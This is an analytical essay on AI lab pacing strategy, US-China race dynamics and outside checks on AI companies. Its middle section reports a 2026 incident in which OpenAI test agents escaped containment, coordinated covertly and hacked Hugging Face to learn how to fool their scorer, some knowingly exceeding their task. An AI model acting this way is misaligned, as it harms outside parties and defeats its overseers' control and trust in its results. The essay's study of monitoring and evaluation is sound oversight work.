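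Anthropic is unlikely to have that much time. CA23 thinks its real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research, and expects that lead to be less than a month. CA23 infers this from the company's behaviour, and Amodei describes his aims differently. But Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports him saying that Anthropic gave up much of a lead of several months with one delay, when it kept Mythos from general release between February and June.

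### Slowing down in 2023 and in 2026

In September, Amodei wrote that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023. He said that studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

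Dario Amodei's position changed in stages. In an earlier interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he called a pause "just not possible". He said America's adversaries would keep building AI, and investors with trillions of dollars opposed even slight restraint. He wanted safety measures that would slow AI only a little or not at all. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for the government to have the power to block model releases. By September he wanted to slow AI development.

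Much of this looks like a reasonable response to new evidence, since nothing like the Hugging Face attack had happened in 2023. His point about weak models is also reasonable for laboratory research.

But research is only one use for extra time. Amodei now says that pacing would also give the public longer to deliberate about AI, which was just as true in 2023. Governments could have trained evaluators or begun discussing with China how to verify an agreement, neither of which required a deceptive model. At the time, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* described the safety community's lack of interest in slowing down as misjudged. A slowdown in 2023 would probably have gained something, though it might have gained less than it seemed to if companies had later caught up using better chips.

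Amodei's comparison with bacteria also raises a problem for his current plan. If researchers could learn little about the models of 2026 from weaker ones, they may also learn little from the models of 2026 about AI far more capable than people. He was probably right that the models of 2023 were poor subjects for safety research, but wrong to conclude that slowing down made little sense.

### Whether racing China defeats its purpose

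Amodei wants the United States to slow down while keeping, or even widening, its lead over China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* examines this plan with a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. What the players do depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and how certain they are that there is a prize at all. There are four possible outcomes:

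- Both players pause.
- Both race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage.
- The leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

The newspaper thinks Amodei's plan assumes that China will sprint and export controls will hold it back. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. In September, Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing information with Beijing about AI incidents. Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins" makes matters worse, because the larger the winner's advantage, the less reason either side has to agree.

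Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A slightly better model doesn't give a country military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and logistics. China might also react badly to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants for America. Bauschard also questions whether the American government would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other things irrelevant.

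Amodei would presumably answer that careful developers can keep control of AI and that a lead gives them time to be careful. This is possible, but it depends on how hard AI is to control, which he and his critics disagree about. He also hasn't ruled out cooperation with China. In November he praised the White House for setting up a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. His access to unreleased models gives him little advantage over a diplomat in judging whether the Chinese government would go further.

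### The case against slowing down

Huang, Zuckerberg and Sacks think it is a mistake to slow down at all. Their main strategic argument, which Sacks used against the May order, is that delay could give China the lead. Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, argued similarly in July that holding back the most advanced AI tools for several weeks would probably harm innovation, according to *AI #176 Part 2*.

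Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, generously assuming that it starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. Lifland estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges.

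Constantin reports that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February, and that in October it said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That suggests a gap of about eight months, at least in hacking. If that gap is typical, the waiting period could eventually use up about half of America's lead. Sacks is right that this is a serious drawback, though it would not put China ahead. His argument would be stronger if he had not also supported selling chips to China, which could shrink the same lead.

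Lifland's estimates are harder to reconcile with the view that small delays are enough. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research would continue. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this effect.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that pacing would entrench Anthropic and other large companies. A rule that slows every developer equally would indeed tend to keep them in their current order, with Anthropic near the top. But Meta would gain less from such a rule, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, is also worried. He wrote in November that a good future probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. So Zuckerberg is not simply following the advice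 of Meta's experts when he opposes limits.

### Whether leaders overrate capability

A different criticism applies to Amodei and to many of the people who think he is too cautious or not cautious enough. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that many AI chief executives are technological determinists who expect superintelligence to overcome every social obstacle. Some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same assumption, so they concentrate on slowing the technology.

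In medicine, for example, Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They want people to work out how to make testing faster while keeping it safe. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will.

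Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that success on tasks with checkable answers, such as proving theorems, shows that AI can do open-ended research. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The agents were from earlier in 2026, so the result may soon be out of date, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

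Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, the most neglected defence. If they are right, leaders who argue about the speed of the frontier are neglecting something more useful. GLM-5.3 supports their view because it shows that holding back one company's model does not keep its abilities out of the world for long. So does Anthropic's report that limiting Mythos to selected partners for months gave many companies time to secure their systems before others could use similar models against them.

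Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, so they aren't arguing for going as fast as possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor warned earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble past technologies. They prefer measures that would help in either case. Amodei's critics in the safety movement would reply that if AI research is automated, institutions may have months to adapt instead of decades.

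### Why leaders might share a mistake

Each company can make a sensible decision and still contribute to a bad result. Imagine two equally good laboratories competing for a prize worth 100, which neither gets if there is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both are careful, 20% if one hurries and 30% if both do. A laboratory that hurries against a careful rival wins 80% of the time. The table shows what one laboratory can expect to gain:

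| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory is careful | 45 | 16 |
| Laboratory hurries | 64 | 35 |

Hurrying has a higher expected payoff for each laboratory, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry without having misunderstood anything, which triples the chance of catastrophe and leaves each expecting 35 instead of the 45 it would expect if both were careful. Being careful is the better choice only for a laboratory that counts a catastrophe as a loss of more than 190 on top of the lost prize. Even then, a leader who thinks a rival's victory would itself be a catastrophe has a reason to hurry. Kim compares the industry to an arms race for this reason in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*.

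Money strengthens the pressure to keep developing AI. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that it is very hard for civilisation to restrain it. Commitments like Anthropic's computing deals also make stopping more expensive every year, because a company that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power needs revenue to pay for it.

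Few leaders gain anything from concluding that their own company should not exist. One who did would have to give up a fortune, disappoint thousands of colleagues and admit to having made the danger worse. The company would probably replace them with someone who disagreed, so its leaders would still believe in building AI. Founders' overconfidence also makes it easier for each of them to think that their own company should lead.

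They may also have inherited the same mistake from science fiction. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that the debate about AI grew out of 1990s science fiction, in which machines suddenly surpass people and then destroy or serve them. That origin doesn't make the idea false, but if Amodei, Altman and their critics all absorbed the same story when young, their agreement that superintelligence is coming is weaker evidence than it looks.

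### Amodei's case against stopping

Amodei says that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, powerful AI's benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely.

The danger from authoritarian states is a good reason for one company or country not to stop alone, but it would not apply to a pause that China had agreed to and others could verify. Alexander likewise supports working for a global pause but opposes telling safety-minded companies and their staff to stop regardless of what others do. He argues that if no global pause happens, people will need companies that take the danger seriously, and many of those would be gone if they had already stopped.

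Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that people who resign and raise the alarm clearly achieve something. Coxon's case supports the second point, since Kim reports that Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views and company leaders called for pacing within days. A whole company might not achieve as much by closing, because it could close only once and would lose its influence over everyone else.

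Lifland suggests a course between the two. America would pause first, to gain time and show China it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead, so a slowdown by America alone would not be enough. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, a pause would be harder to justify. Neither has evidence that could settle how many years safety research needs.

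The benefits of AI are a reason to build it eventually, but they don't determine how soon, except for people who would die waiting for a cure. Amodei's case therefore depends heavily on his belief that people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The pledge it dropped in February would have given outsiders a way to hold Anthropic to its word.

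## What outside checks can establish

Outsiders can inspect records of what AI models have done, but not Anthropic's belief that it can build AI safely. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face, OpenAI and independent investigators all published accounts of it.

### What happened in July

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the system was its own. Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports OpenAI's statement that it had been testing how well its models could hack, and that it had lowered their guardrails and prompted them to pursue "advanced exploitation". According to OpenAI, the models had then escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get secret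 information that would help them pass the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) is less flattering to the company. In late May, a team there had noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how serious this was. OpenAI had also not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. A company gains little from such admissions, so they are fairly credible. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That estimate favours the company, and the outside investigators did not check it.

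Those investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators also revised the explanation of the motive, reporting that the agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but joined anyway.

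OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the gaps, it gave them roughly a thousand more. They took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity, but that the set contained only a bit over 90% of that activity because many transcripts had parts missing. This is much better than taking a company's word for it. But the investigators could not question the main model or fetch data from OpenAI's systems themselves. There was also far too much for three people to read, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

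Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt and that some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. By OpenAI's count, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI had told its models to hack, lowered their safeguards, and given them a great deal of time on problems that may have had no honest solution. This makes the incident a poor guide to how the models treat ordinary customers. It is still worrying, because companies need to run such tests and nobody had told the agents to attack another company.

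The main remaining disagreement is about blame. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta counts 80 known incidents and blames a culture that puts growth before safety, while OpenAI replies that every major laboratory has the same problem. METR's investigation can't settle this because METR had agreed with OpenAI not to examine the safeguards or the company's response. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. A court may be able to demand documents on these matters.

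### Six kinds of check

| Check | What it can reveal | Who controls it | Claims it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, training, internal safeguards | The company admits them and agrees the terms | Capability and risk |
| Outside audits | Whether a company keeps its safety rules | The company or the law, depending on the scheme | Risk |
| Published risk reports | Test results and the reasoning behind them | Usually the company | Capability and risk |
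| Incident reports | Accidents and near misses | The company, which has to notice them first | Risk, some capability |
| Whistleblowers | What a company leaves out | The employee, whom the company can dismiss | Mostly risk |
| Technical staff in government | Results of the state's own tests | The government, if it can get the model | Capability, some risk |

Outside checks can test the facts that a strategy relies on, but they can't settle whether the strategy, such as a compulsory wait, is wise. METR has people inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it could in principle measure at both companies whether AI is speeding up AI research, which the companies' leaders disagree about. Its first assessment at OpenAI covers only one large training run, which would not be enough to answer that question.

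### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to test models mostly when they were nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. The danger a model poses also depends on how well the company monitors it, which nobody can learn by testing the finished product.

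In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, an AI evaluator, employee-level access to its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have offices, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can object publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

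OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. The terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not pre-approved, and no assessor can read the staff's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This is well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. OpenAI says that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

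*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This right is valuable because, as Milgrom and Roberts' work explains, officials can draw conclusions from a company's silence only if they know that it had something to disclose.

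### Audits, reports and government testers

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits don't start until 2028. The auditors whom companies must hire under the White House accord should start work sooner. Because companies replace their models often, an annual audit will probably be more useful for checking whether a company follows its own procedures than for judging its latest model.

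Risk reports can appear faster. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could include. Mowshowitz finds that the companies' own risk reports often contain things that embarrass them, so they are more than advertising, but he thinks a company could easily game such a report.

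From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California already requires reports within 15 days. But deadlines help only after someone has noticed the problem, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. METR wants companies to keep systematic logs and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Incident counts are hard to compare because a company that looks harder will find more.

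Governments that employ people who can test models depend less on the companies. With enough of these staff, officials could repeat a test like the one Amazon ran on Fable 5 in June instead of deciding whom to believe. They would learn mostly about the model's capabilities and little about how carefully the company behaves when no one is checking. The public may learn even less, because the hacking tests that Trump ordered in June are classified.

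### The October dismissals

Evaluators also need employees to tell them where to look. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he was accused of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies leaking anything.

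OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It would not give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

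Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't properly publish, or it may have used a vague rule to get rid of critics. Either way, the effect on the remaining staff could be much the same. If the person whose job was to talk to METR can be dismissed over how he did it, and nobody can see which rule he broke, a cautious colleague will say less to the next evaluator. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened. METR was among the assessors in November, though with less access than Altman had promised.

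California's SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns, but such a law is hard to apply when the employer gives another reason for firing them. Staff also need someone outside the company to tell. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked for ways to report risks anonymously and for a promise not to retaliate. One of them, Jacob Hilton, complained that employees who found their company breaking a commitment could report it only to the company itself, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*.

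### Whether companies can capture their evaluators

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, though it concedes the parallel is imperfect. The history of bank supervision gives some reason to worry. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine how it supervised banks. In his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), staff described too much deference to the banks and a fear of speaking up, and one recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. Their accounts resemble Kwak's cultural capture, although they were speaking with hindsight.

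Supervision can still do good. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared similar American banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors. The banks that received more attention held safer loans, without lower profits or slower growth. This suggests that having an inspector who is somewhat too friendly may be much better than having no inspector.

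AI evaluators are in a weaker position than bank examiners, who work for the state and don't need an invitation. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also needs companies to keep giving it access. Wijk and colleagues say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful, because its work at OpenAI is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers.

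Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He is right that six people can't read everything, but a small team can still keep a company honest if the evaluators choose where to look and the company doesn't know where they will look next. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and decides which staff they may speak to. It is encouraging that METR got more data in August by asking for it, but OpenAI could have refused.

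This is the best argument for David Robinson's view that voluntary promises are no substitute for law. Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture around risk when he resigned. Amodei partly agrees, and wants Congress to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. A law could stop a company from withdrawing evaluators' access after an unwelcome finding, and would also cover companies that never volunteered. But it would need serious penalties. The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's law is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it covers.
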